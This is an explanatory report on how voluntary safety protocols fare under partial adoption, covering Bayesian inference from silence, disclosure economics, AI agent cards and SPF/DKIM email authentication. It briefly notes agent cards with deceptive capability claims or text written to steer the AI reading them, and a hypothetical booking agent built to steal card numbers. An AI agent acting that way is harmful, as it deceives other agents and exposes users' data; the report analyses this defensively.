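# How safety protocols fare when most participants decline to adopt them

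## Voluntary safety protocols and the meaning of silence

A voluntary safety protocol is a technical standard that lets a party attach information about itself to a message, website or piece of software so that others can judge whether to deal with that party. Email authentication, encrypted web connections and privacy seals all started out as optional, and standards for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks such as booking or buying with little human supervision) are still optional. Early on, few parties use such a protocol, so anyone who looks for this information must decide how to treat those who don't provide it.

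Suppose an AI agent planning a client's trip finds a second agent that offers to book hotels. To use it, the first agent must hand over the client's name, dates and card number. The booking agent publishes nothing about who runs it, what it may do with the data or whether anyone has tested it. If the first agent refuses, it may struggle to find a better-documented alternative, because most agents publish very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found nothing for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. For 21 of the agents, it found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only seven published stable technical identifiers that a website could use to verify them.

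Public information about agents is even scarcer on the open internet. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million domains for "agent cards", the machine-readable files in which agents that use the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol describe themselves, and collected 310 valid ones. Most of those domains presumably host no agent, so the ratio is not an adoption rate. Even if an agent had a card, the trip planner would still have to guess how safe it was, because none of the card's 14 standard fields is for test results or a safety policy.

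A participant is any party that could adopt a protocol, such as a mail domain, a website, a phone carrier or an AI agent. Safety metadata is anything attached to a participant or message that is meant to help a receiver judge its safety, such as an identity, a policy, test results or a list of permissions. An adopter supplies this metadata, while a non-adopter stays silent. The receiver is the party that sees the metadata, or its absence, and decides whether to go ahead.

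A receiver also needs a rule for when the metadata is missing or it cannot complete a check. Under a fail-open default, the interaction goes ahead. Under a fail-closed default, the receiver refuses it. Engineers mostly use these terms for faults inside a single system, where failing open is considered a weakness. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "failing open" as one in which a product encounters an error and falls back to a less secure state than it needed to, often because its designers wanted to keep it working and hold down support costs. The preferred alternative is close to what NIST, the US standards institute, calls *fail secure*, which means shutting down functions in a way that preserves the secure state when something breaks. This preference makes sense because a wrongly refused customer will complain while a wrongly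 admitted intruder will keep quiet, so the errors of a fail-closed system are discovered sooner.

That reasoning works when every legitimate user has a credential, but much less well when four out of five honest parties have never obtained one.

### Identity, promise and behaviour

When metadata is absent, a receiver may lack evidence of who a participant is, what it promises, or how it behaves, depending on what the metadata would have established. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates these in its catalogue of technical systems that could surround agents. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person, such as a company. Commitment devices enforce agreements between agents. Certification gives assurance about an agent's properties and conduct, such as which data it collects and which tools it can access.

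In the hotel case, a digital signature could show that the booking agent's card came from the company that owns the domain. A published policy could promise that the company deletes payment card numbers after each booking. Only an audit, a test or a record of past dealings could provide evidence of whether it does.

People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of an agent registry on the Ethereum blockchain, warns against doing this with two existing technologies. Decentralized identifiers establish identity but not a reputation for behaviour, and the certificates that browsers check authenticate a domain without vouching for its owner's conduct. A2A signatures, which are optional, have the same limit. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about an agent's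 abilities, or text written to steer the AI system that reads it. Two annotators on their team read all 310 cards, and their final labels marked 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. They read only the text of the cards, so they could assess what the agents' operators wrote but not what the agents do.

Identity does affect conduct indirectly. An anonymous operator can break a promise and come back the next day under a new name. A client who knows which company runs the booking agent can complain, sue or warn others, which is why Chan and colleagues expect counterparties to deal more readily with agents bound to a legal entity.

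A participant's silence about safety is ambiguous. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), a proposal to give each running instance of an AI system an identifier with information attached, observes that the information a person needs before engaging with a system may not exist or may be inaccessible. A booking agent's developer, for example, may never have run a safety test, or may have run one but kept the results private or published them in a form that another agent cannot find. The receiver cannot tell these cases apart and has to rely on what silent participants are like in general.

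### What silence reveals

Let b be the share of participants that are bad, in the sense that dealing with them brings a loss. Let dG be the share of good participants that disclose, and dB the share of bad ones that do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a silent participant is bad:

P(bad given silence) = b(1 − dB) / [b(1 − dB) + (1 − b)(1 − dG)]

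The top line counts the silent participants that are bad, and the bottom line counts everyone who is silent.

Suppose 5% of participants are bad (b = 5%) and none of them ever discloses (dB = 0). Among 1,000 participants, 950 are good and 50 are bad. If 20% of the good participants disclose, 760 remain silent alongside the 50 bad ones, so a silent participant is bad with probability 50/810, or 6.2%. The receiver would have estimated 5% before observing the silence, so the silence provides almost no information. If 98% of the good participants disclose, only 19 remain silent alongside the 50 bad ones, and the probability rises to 50/69, or 72%. The increase comes entirely from more good participants disclosing, since the bad ones stay silent in both cases.

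The climb between those two points is uneven, because silence becomes informative mostly in the last stretch of a protocol's spread. Silence multiplies the odds that a participant is bad by (1 − dB)/(1 − dG), where dB and dG are the shares of bad and good participants who disclose. If no bad participants disclose, the multiplier is 1.25 when a fifth of the good ones do, 2 when half do, and 50 when 98% do. Even at 80% adoption among the good, about four in five silent participants are still good.

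All this assumed that bad participants stay away, which is generous. If they disclose at the same rate as good ones, the multiplier is exactly one, and silence gives no information about whether a participant is bad, whatever the level of adoption. They may also disclose more. With b still at 5% and dG at 20%, but dB at 40%, 190 good and 20 bad participants out of 1,000 disclose. A participant that discloses is then bad with probability 20/210, or 9.5%, compared with 30/790, or 3.8%, for a silent one. A receiver that favours adopters is therefore choosing from the group with the higher share of bad participants.

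Edelman (2009) showed in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that the seals websites display to reassure visitors should raise a rational visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites carry them more often than untrustworthy ones do. In his data, sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Economists use the term adverse selection for this pattern, in which those who take up a signal are worse, on average, than those who do not.

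The formula is hard to apply in practice because it requires separate disclosure rates for good and bad participants. A receiver can count how many participants disclose overall, but splitting that count requires telling good participants from bad, which is what the metadata was meant to do. Edelman could compare the two groups because he had independent data on how sites behaved. Receivers who set a policy for silent AI agents are mostly guessing at both b and dB.

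### When refusal pays

A probability does not settle what to do. Let V be what the receiver gains from a good deal and L what it loses from a bad one, and write p for the probability that a silent participant is bad. Going ahead yields (1 − p)V − pL on average, and refusing yields nothing. Refusal is therefore the better choice when pL exceeds (1 − p)V, which rearranges to:

p > V/(V + L)

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents. Admitting a malicious agent exposes every later step in the workflow, but too many false alarms shut out legitimate agents and may leave the task undone. They say deployments differ in how much of each error they can tolerate, so they prescribe no universal rule.

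Suppose a bad deal costs ten times what a good one brings, L = 10V. The threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. With 5% of participants bad and none of those disclosing, the 6.2% suspicion at 20% adoption falls short of it, and the receiver should deal with silent participants. At 98% adoption the 72% is far past it. Setting the formula for silence equal to the threshold, with dB = 0, gives the crossing point:

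1 − dG = bL / [(1 − b)V] = 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53

The switch happens when about 47% of good participants disclose. If half of the bad participants also disclose, the threshold rises to about 74%, because silence is then weaker evidence that a participant is bad.

At 20% adoption, a receiver that deals with every silent participant in the thousand gains 760V from the good ones and loses 500V to the bad ones, for a net gain of 260V that a fail-closed receiver gives up. At 98% adoption, the same fail-open rule gains 19V and still loses 500V, for a net loss of 481V. Fail-open is therefore a reasonable rule while a protocol is new and a harmful one when adoption is nearly universal. The receiver may not notice the change, because its losses to bad participants stay at 500V while the honest business that used to offset them shrinks.

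Strictly, V is the advantage of this deal over the next best option, so it also changes as adoption spreads. When hardly any booking agents disclose, the trip planner's next best option may be not to book at all. Once most disclose, the planner can easily turn to another agent, so V shrinks and the threshold for refusal drops.

Engineers had reached a similar policy for encryption for a different reason. Dukhovni (2014) described it in *Opportunistic Security*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Older security protocols offered either full protection or no connection, and when users had trouble connecting, operators often switched the protection off for everyone. Dukhovni instead proposes treating unencrypted communication as the baseline and using as much protection as both sides support. He suggests that encryption might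 become compulsory once all but a negligible fraction of parties can encrypt. The parallel is loose in one respect, because the harm comes from eavesdroppers and a mail server without encryption is not itself dishonest.

Dukhovni also allows a receiver to refuse a party whose advertised protection fails, even while it accepts parties that advertise none. The formula supports this distinction. If a mechanism works reliably, honest participants seldom advertise it and then fail to provide it, so such a failure is much stronger evidence of an attack than silence is when most participants are silent.

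However, a single figure for L leaves out a lot. If 5% of participants are bad and none of them disclose, the switch moves as follows.

| Loss from a bad deal | Refuse when P(bad given silence) exceeds | Share of good participants disclosing at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| V | 50% | 95% |
| 5V | 17% | 74% |
| 10V | 9.1% | 47% |
| More than 19V | Less than 5% | None: refusal pays from the start |

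Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for finding and assessing agents through a blockchain, calls for security in proportion to the value at risk, with examples ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. The loss from a spoiled pizza order is roughly the value of a good one, so a receiver can keep dealing with unknown agents until adoption is almost complete. For a diagnosis, it should refuse them even before the protocol has begun to spread. A single default set for the average case would be too strict for pizza orders and too lax for diagnoses. The share of bad participants is probably also higher where more money is at stake, since that attracts fraud. Dukhovni exempts sensitive applications from his permissive baseline.

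*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) deals with the problem by separating reputation from trust. Reputation is an agent's public record of reliability, while trust is a private threshold that the delegating party sets for each task, so an agent with a good record may still fall short when the stakes are high. The paper also describes an option between acceptance and refusal, in which agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight. A cap reduces L but does not change p. Even if the trip planner cannot learn more about the booking agent, it can provide a single-use card number with a spending limit, which may make it worth dealing with an unknown agent that was too risky at full exposure.

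The calculation so far has treated dG and dB as fixed, but they are not. When receivers refuse participants that don't disclose, honest participants gain a reason to disclose, and so do dishonest ones if they can produce the metadata easily. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could apply such pressure by warning others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, as browsers flag websites without HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection. Whether such a warning raises dG or dB is an empirical question, and older protocols provide a long record of evidence. The main questions are whether adoption is driven by falling costs, pressure from large receivers, the law, or something else, and whether the participants that comply are more honest than the rest or only appear to be.

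## Who chooses to adopt: the theory of voluntary signals

How much a receiver can learn from silence depends on which participants stay silent, and participants decide based on how they expect receivers to interpret silence. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1970s, using examples such as used cars, job applicants and boxes of fruit. Their conclusions depend heavily on whether anyone can check participants' claims.

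### Why everyone should disclose

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box that can hold up to 100. The seller may put any true label on the box, or none, but cannot profit from a false one, because buyers can count the apples later and enforce a guarantee. If the seller guarantees at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have guaranteed seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they assume an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and states the true number.

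With many participants, the same result comes about in stages. Suppose safety runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with equal numbers of participants at each level, and receivers pay according to the level they expect. If everyone is silent, receivers expect the average, 3. Participants at levels 4 and 5 can do better by disclosing, so they do. The average among the rest is now 2, which gives participants at level 3 a reason to disclose. The average then drops to 1.5, participants at level 2 disclose too, and only the worst stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

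Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The salesman's report must lead the buyer to expect at least the quality that full disclosure would show, since otherwise he would have disclosed everything. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, and so cannot overestimate some products without underestimating others. The buyer's estimate must therefore always match what full disclosure would show. The salesman can't gain by withholding facts because the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is as bad as it could be.

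If this reasoning held for AI agents, voluntary disclosure would be enough. Yet the developers of prominent agents publish nothing for more than half of the safety entries reviewers looked for. Older markets have similar gaps. Most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless they have to, even when the city sends them a scorecard to put on the door, according to *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015).

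### Where unravelling stops

The simplest obstacle is the cost of disclosing. Suppose it is 1.2 in the five-level example, in the same units as safety. When everyone is silent, only participants at level 5 gain by disclosing, because they net 3.8 instead of the average of 3. Once they disclose, the average among the silent falls to 2.5, so participants at level 4, who would net 2.8, disclose too. The average then falls to 2. A participant at level 3 would net only 1.8 by disclosing, so it stays silent, as does everyone below it. Three fifths of the population therefore never disclose, and most of them are above the lowest safety level.

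The cost of disclosing deters good participants most when nearly all participants are good. If 5% are bad and receivers pay in proportion to the chance that a participant is good, a silent participant earns 95% of the full price. A good participant can gain at most the remaining 5% by disclosing, so it stays silent if disclosing costs more than that.

Another obstacle is that a silent participant may have nothing to disclose. Milgrom's proof requires that the buyer can verify even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Dye (1985) dropped that requirement in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, where company managers may or may not have received any news. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (2016), a seller's quality test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and withholds a bad one, so buyers cannot tell whether silence means a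 bad result or an inconclusive one.

In the five-level example, suppose only half of the participants at each level have ever run a safety test. Those without results are silent, and their average level is 3. If tested participants at levels 1 and 2 also stay silent, the average for the whole silent group is about 2.6. A tested participant at level 3 then does better by disclosing, while one at level 2 does better by staying silent, even though receivers estimate the group's average correctly. If 90% of participants have results, the silent group's average falls far enough that tested participants at level 2 disclose and only those at level 1 stay silent. Wider testing can therefore increase disclosure even if nobody has to publish. It can also backfire, because a seller who expects buyers to demand results may choose not to test at all, a possibility Jin and colleagues trace to earlier work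 on quality testing.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable facts, up to that limit. The same could happen with a short safety summary if participants choose what goes into it.

Even when disclosure is free and everyone has something to disclose, receivers may fail to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 324 subjects, who played 45 rounds in randomly matched pairs. In each round, a computer showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and receivers should guess 1 whenever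 the sender is silent.

About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 reported their number, but many with lower numbers did not. The experimenters varied whether subjects kept the same role throughout and whether they learned the true number after each round.

| Treatment | Senders reporting a 1 | Senders reporting a 2 | Senders reporting a 3 | Average guess after silence | True average after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
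| No feedback, fixed roles | 11% | 42% | 82% | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 11% | 43% | 78% | 2.28 | 1.80 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 11% | 50% | 85% | 1.90 | 1.68 |

Without feedback, a sender with a 2 earned more by hiding it, because receivers then guessed higher than 2 on average. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers. In the fixed-role group, they believed that 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42% had. Raising the stakes tenfold hardly reduced receivers' losses. Playing as senders did not correct their mistakes either, and some subjects who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were too trusting as receivers.

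Only feedback after every round brought behaviour close to the theory. In the last 15 rounds with feedback, receivers guessed 1.50 after silence, and the true average was 1.46. Even then, a third of senders with a 2 hid it in the last five rounds. Showing subjects a table of how often senders had reported each number made no significant difference to their guesses.

Receivers of safety metadata seldom get such feedback. A trip planner that gives a card number to a silent booking agent may discover a leak months later and be unable to trace it to that deal. If it refuses the agent, it learns nothing about how the agent would have behaved. A software receiver can apply a sceptical rule consistently, but whoever writes the rule has the same difficulty finding out what silent participants are like.

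### When nobody can check the claim

Grossman's seller cannot label a box as fuller than it is, because buyers will count the apples. Many safety claims have no such check, and then the participants with the best products may be the ones to leave. Akerlof (1970) described this in *The Market for "Lemons"*, with used cars as the example. Suppose half the cars are good and worth 10 to a buyer, half are bad and worth 5, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Buyers will pay at most the average, 7.5. An owner who values a good car at 9 will keep it, so only bad cars remain for sale and the price falls to 5.

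Spence (1973) argued in *Job Market Signaling* that if talented workers find education easier to get than others do, employers can take a degree as evidence of talent, even if it taught its holder nothing useful, because less talented workers would find the degree not worth getting. Receivers need more knowledge in this case than in Grossman's. Grossman points out that in Spence's later model of warranties, buyers must know the statistical relationship between warranties and quality, whereas buyers of apples need only think through the seller's motives.

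*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies both models to AI agents that hire other agents. An A2A card lists an agent's skills but has no field for how often the agent succeeds at them. Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which AI systems call outside tools, also lack such a field. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore publish identical descriptions.

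In Mittal's model, a provider's agent succeeds with either a high probability, r_H, or a low one, r_L. Each provider knows its agent's probability, but callers see only what the provider advertises. Advertising is free, and nobody verifies the claims. A provider earns B(ρ) when callers believe its agent succeeds with probability ρ, and B rises with ρ.

Under these conditions, no advertisement can distinguish the two types (Theorem 1). If one message led callers to expect more than another, any provider sending the weaker message could switch to the stronger one at no cost and earn more, so the arrangement would not last. In equilibrium, callers must therefore hold the same belief about every provider, and the correct belief is the population average. This is a pooling outcome, in which honest and dishonest participants send the same signal. In a separating outcome, they send different signals,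 and receivers can tell them apart.

Corollary 1.1 adds an earlier stage, in which a provider can pay κ to become reliable. A single provider is too small to change the population average, so it earns the same whether or not it pays. No provider therefore pays, and reliability across the market falls to r_L. Good providers may also leave if they can earn more elsewhere than the average price, as owners of good cars do in Akerlof's model.

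The collapse is total because providers in the model profit from reliability only through callers' beliefs about it. Real developers have other reasons to invest in reliability. An unsafe agent can harm its own operator or lead to a lawsuit, and an identifiable company that lies about its product may face legal penalties. The corollary therefore fits anonymous operators better than established firms.

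### What a signal must cost

Theorem 2 adds a credential that providers can earn by passing a test. It costs a reliable provider c_H and an unreliable one c_H + c, where c is the extra cost of faking. Let g be the gain from being thought reliable, B(r_H) − B(r_L). A separating equilibrium exists if and only if:

c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H

The first condition makes the credential worth its price to a reliable provider. The second makes it too expensive for an unreliable one, whose total cost c_H + c must exceed g. If g is 0.37 and a reliable provider pays 0.10, faking must cost more than about 0.27 extra. A stricter test that costs reliable providers 0.40 would fail the first condition, and none of them would take it, however hard it is to fake.

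Mittal proposes raising c through trial tasks whose answers the caller already knows, signed test results from third parties, and reputation. For reputation, Mittal puts the provider's loss from eventual detection at roughly pgδ/(1 − δ), where p is the chance that callers notice a failure in each period, g is the gain from overclaiming, and δ is the weight the provider gives to the next period relative to the current one. With δ at 0.9, the loss is 0.9g if p is 10%, slightly less than the gain, and 1.8g if p is 20%. An operator that can return under a new name loses almost nothing, whatever the values of p and δ.

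Meeting the condition makes separation possible but does not guarantee it. Equilibria in which nobody seeks the credential can also exist if callers would think poorly of anyone who obtained it. Mittal rules these out by assuming that callers work out who could profit from obtaining the credential. This assumption is demanding, since the subjects in Jin and colleagues' study reasoned badly about senders' motives in a much simpler game.

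Mittal illustrates the theorems with a simulation, averaged over 24 random seeds. Agents succeed 55% of the time if their provider has not invested in reliability and 92% if it has, which gives a g of 0.37. Half of the providers start as investors, and all then repeatedly revise their choices to suit current conditions. With free, unchecked advertising, investment collapses to near zero within a few rounds, and callers get 55% reliability. When faking costs 1.5 times g, 58% of providers invest, and callers get close to 92% because they can avoid the providers that did not. As the cost of faking rises past g, the share of providers that overclaim drops abruptly from a majority to almost none.

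The simulation illustrates the theorems but is not evidence about real agents. Mittal chose the reliabilities and costs, did not query a language model, and assumed that someone could always tell whether an answer was correct. The 58% comes from the assumed spread of investment costs, and the theory predicts almost exactly the same figure.

The model also concerns competence, and its result is weaker for safety. A caller can test competence with a sample task, but a booking agent built to steal card numbers may still book hotels well. It would pass the test as easily as an honest agent, so c would be close to zero. Mittal also assumes that all providers gain the same amount from being trusted, while a fraudulent operator may gain far more than an honest one. If a credential costs 10 and brings an honest shop 5 in extra trade but a fraudulent one 50, only the fraudulent shop will buy it. Such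 a difference could produce the adverse selection that Edelman measured among websites with privacy seals.

### How adoption gets started

These models describe where a market settles, not how it gets there. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, study the path for protocols that become more useful as more people adopt them. Let x be the share of users who have adopted, B(x) the benefit to each adopter, and c the cost of adopting (here the whole cost, not just the extra cost of faking). Users wait until the benefit exceeds the cost, so adoption sustains itself only after x reaches the point where:

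B(x) > c

Below this tipping point nobody adopts, even if everyone would be better off if all did. The tipping point depends on how quickly benefits grow with adoption. If the benefit is proportional to x and the cost is a quarter of the maximum benefit, the tipping point is at 25%. Ozment and Schechter prefer a logarithmic curve, B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), in which early adopters contribute most of the value. With a maximum benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, that curve puts the tipping point at about 3%. By contrast, proposed security upgrades to the system that routes traffic between networks bring no security benefit until a large number of networks have deployed them, as Gill, Schapira and Goldberg note in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*.

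Protocols that prove who sent a message have an additional difficulty. Suppose Bob can check signatures and receives an unsigned email that claims to come from Alice. The email is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may be genuine if she has never adopted signing. When Bob does not know whether she signs, he can accept unsigned mail and lose most of the benefit of checking, or reject it and lose contact with everyone who has not adopted. Losing those contacts is a drawback on top of the cost of the technology, so it raises the tipping point.

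Ozment and Schechter suggest letting adopters announce, in a record that attackers cannot forge or hide, that they always sign their mail. Recipients could then reject unsigned mail sent under an adopter's name while still accepting it from people who have made no such announcement. Each adopter would protect its own name without waiting for others to adopt.

They also list ways to get a protocol past its tipping point. An authority can require everyone, or only some participants, to adopt it. Designers can bundle it with something early adopters want, or add features that are useful within a single organisation. Groups can agree to adopt it together, and a government or industry body can subsidise the cost. Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for controlling remote computers, spread easily because people mostly used it to reach their own organisation's servers, so a company got nearly the full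 benefit without waiting for others to adopt it. A partial requirement was less effective for HTTPS. Visa and Mastercard made online merchants use it, but in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 website certificates, compared with 40 million registered .com domains.

The benefit of adopting safety metadata comes largely from receivers that refuse non-adopters. Suppose adoption costs a participant 5, and its business would be worth 100 if every receiver dealt with it. If receivers holding a share R of that business refuse non-adopters, not adopting costs the participant 100R. Adoption is worthwhile when 100R exceeds 5, which means the refusing receivers must hold more than 5% of the business. Their combined share matters rather than their number, so one receiver with 6% is enough even though a thousand with 4% between them would not be.

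Adoption can stall partway because participants' costs vary in practice. Suppose honest participants' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20% of the value of their business, and 5% of all participants are bad and never adopt. Some receivers lose so much from a bad deal that they refuse silent participants from the start. If these receivers hold 6% of the business, every honest participant with a cost below 6% adopts, which is 30% of them. Other receivers, who lose ten times as much from a bad deal as they gain from a good one, start refusing silent participants only once about 47% of honest participants have adopted, so adoption stops at 30%. If the first group holds 10% of the business instead, half of the honest participants adopt and the second group starts refusing too. If the two groups together hold more than 20%, every honest participant then adopts.

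Dishonest participants respond to the same pressure. Suppose again that adopting costs every honest participant 5, and that faking the metadata costs a dishonest one c more, as in Mittal's model. The gain from adopting is now 100R, so dishonest participants stay out only if c exceeds 100R − 5. When refusing receivers hold 10% of the business, c must exceed 5 to deter dishonest participants. When all receivers refuse, it must exceed 95. Metadata that separated honest from dishonest participants under light pressure may stop doing so once refusal becomes common. If the metadata is only a self-declaration (a claim nobody has checked), faking it costs nothing extra, and dishonest participants start to adopt at the same 5% threshold as honest ones.

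## SPF and DKIM: authenticating senders when most mail is unsigned

Email has had voluntary sender authentication for more than twenty years, long enough to see how the theory works in practice. Mail servers pass messages to each other using SMTP, a 1982 protocol that lets the sending computer enter any sender address. A message has two such addresses. The sending server gives one in the MAIL FROM command, and undeliverable mail goes back to it. The reader sees the other in the From line. To show how easily a sender can forge both, Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, sent their own Yahoo account a message that appeared to come from the US immigration service. It reached the inbox without a warning.

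This freedom has legitimate uses, since a newsletter company needs to send mail under its clients' names. But it also helps spammers and fraudsters. The two oldest remedies in wide use, SPF and DKIM, both depend on domain owners choosing to publish DNS records.

### How the two checks work

SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, dates from 2003 and lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send mail in its name. Suppose a hotel sends all its mail from two servers. It publishes one line in the DNS, the public directory that computers use to look up domain names:

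`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.1 ip4:192.0.2.129 -all`

When a server connects to a guest's mail provider and gives the hotel's domain in MAIL FROM, the provider fetches this line and compares the server's address with each entry in turn. The address 192.0.2.1 matches the first entry, so a message from it passes. If an address matches neither entry, the provider reaches "-all", which means the hotel authorises no other servers, and the message fails. If the hotel is less sure its list is complete, it can write "~all" instead, which produces a "softfail".

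The current standard, Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, defines seven results.

| Result | Meaning | Advice to receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | No SPF record, or no usable domain name | Draw no conclusion |
| Neutral | The owner makes no claim about this server | Treat exactly like "none" |
| Pass | The owner authorises this server | Hold the domain responsible for the message |
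| Softfail | The owner thinks this server is probably unauthorised | Look more closely, but do not reject for this alone |
| Fail | The owner does not authorise this server | Reject, mark or deliver, as local policy dictates |
| Temperror | A temporary fault interrupted the check | Accept, or ask the sender to try again later |
| Permerror | The receiver cannot interpret the record | Reject or deliver, as local policy dictates |

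DKIM uses a digital signature instead of a list of servers. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Allman, Callas and colleagues, 2007) was the first standard, and Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011) revised it under the same title. The hotel creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other in the DNS. For each message, its server computes a short fingerprint of the text and certain header lines, including the From line, and signs it with the private key. The server adds the signature to the message, along with the signing domain and a "selector", a label that shows which key to fetch. The guest's provider fetches the public key, recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature.

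A valid DKIM signature shows that the owner of the signing domain took some responsibility for the message, and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. No outside authority has to approve the key, so anyone with a domain can sign. The signing domain does not have to match the domain in the From address.

### Why unauthenticated mail still gets delivered

Both standards are designed to fail open. Kitterman sets no general rule for handling any SPF result, partly because dictating how another organisation handles its mail is difficult and often controversial. Receivers must treat "neutral" like "none" because harsher treatment would discourage domain owners from trying SPF.

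Crocker and colleagues write that receivers "SHOULD NOT determine message acceptability based solely on a lack of any signature", since doing so "would cause severe interoperability problems". They allow for exceptions, such as two organisations that have agreed to sign everything they send each other. They also say receivers should treat a message whose signatures all fail as if it had never been signed.

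Dukhovni would let a receiver refuse a party whose advertised protection fails, but that makes sense only when honest participants rarely fail, and honest email senders regularly fail SPF and DKIM checks. If a student forwards university mail to a Gmail account, the message arrives from the university's server, which is not on the original sender's SPF list. Mailing lists often add a footer, which breaks the DKIM signature. Most lists also put their own address in MAIL FROM, so SPF can pass only for the list's domain, not the author's.

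Suppose a receiver gets 10,000 messages in the hotel's name, of which 100 are forged, and forwarding breaks SPF for 2% of the genuine ones. Then 198 genuine messages and 100 forgeries fail, so rejecting all failures would lose about two genuine messages for every forgery stopped. For a bank with 1,000 forgeries among 10,000 messages and the same 2% breakage, 180 genuine messages and 1,000 forgeries would fail. Rejecting failures is therefore much easier to justify for domains that criminals often imitate.

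Most ways to reduce these false alarms require someone other than the original sender to act. A forwarding service can put its own address in MAIL FROM, or a recipient can exempt a forwarder it trusts. Kitterman points out that a large mail provider may not know all the forwarding services its users rely on.

Treating a broken signature like a missing one also avoids penalizing domains that sign. If broken signatures counted against a message, a domain whose users often post to mailing lists might do better not to sign at all. The rule doesn't help forgers, because a message with a fake signature is treated as unsigned.

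For *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), Hu and Wang sent 12 forged messages in August 2017 to accounts at each of 35 popular email services, using three sender domains. Although 31 of the services checked SPF, DKIM or both, 33 put at least one forgery in the inbox. Services with no checks let through 56% to 100% of the forgeries, depending on the imitated domain. Those that checked SPF, DKIM and DMARC, a later protocol that lets domain owners publish instructions for handling failures, let through 3% to 61%. The checks reduced the number of forgeries delivered, but many services still delivered mail that had failed them unless the imitated domain had asked for rejection.

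A service could also deliver a suspicious message with a warning, but only nine of the 35 ever showed one. In experiments with 913 participants, Hu and Wang found that warnings made people less likely to click on a phishing link, though the effect was weaker in a realistic phishing test than when participants knew they were playing a role. When a forger used the address of someone in the recipient's contacts, 25 of the services made the forgery look more authentic by displaying details such as that person's photo, name card or past messages alongside it.

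### Two decades of partial adoption

SPF records are easy to survey because they sit at a predictable place in the DNS. DKIM keys are harder to find because looking one up requires the selector, which appears only in signed messages. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022), a technical report for the European Commission, is the largest recent SPF survey, and *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) is the most detailed.

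| Date | Domains surveyed | Share with an SPF record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Top million | 36.7% | Earlier survey cited by Czybik and colleagues |
| January 2017 | Top million | 47.7% | Hu and Wang |
| October 2017 | Top million | 49.3% | Hu and Wang |
| April–June 2021 | 247 million | 31.4% | Bayer and colleagues |
| January–May 2023 | 12.8 million | 56.5% | Czybik and colleagues |
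| May 2023 | Top million | 60.2% | Czybik and colleagues |

Among the top million domains, SPF adoption grew by about two percentage points a year between 2017 and 2023, although the surveys used different popularity rankings. The much lower figure for 2021 comes from a sample that includes far more obscure domains. Many domains never handle mail. Among those in the top million that can receive it, the share with an SPF record rose from 56.4% in January 2017 to 79.3% in 2023. Owners of domains that cannot receive mail still have a reason to publish a record, since a forger can use any domain name. The record "v=spf1 -all" declares that a domain sends no mail, and Czybik and colleagues found it on just over 200,000 domains that could not receive mail.

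Hu and colleagues contacted the administrators of 4,000 popular domains in 2017 to find out why adoption was so slow. Only nine took part, seven in writing and two in person, so their answers show some of the reasons but not how common they are. One said that publishing an SPF record mainly protected other providers' customers. This administrator wanted everyone who wrote to the organisation's users to have SPF, but had little motive to set it up for the organisation's own domain. Two said that domains without records generally suffered no penalty. In terms of the earlier model, this was because receivers that refused non-adopters held almost none of the business.

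The services these administrators ran showed the same imbalance. Of the eight that could be measured, seven checked incoming mail against all three protocols, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records of their own.

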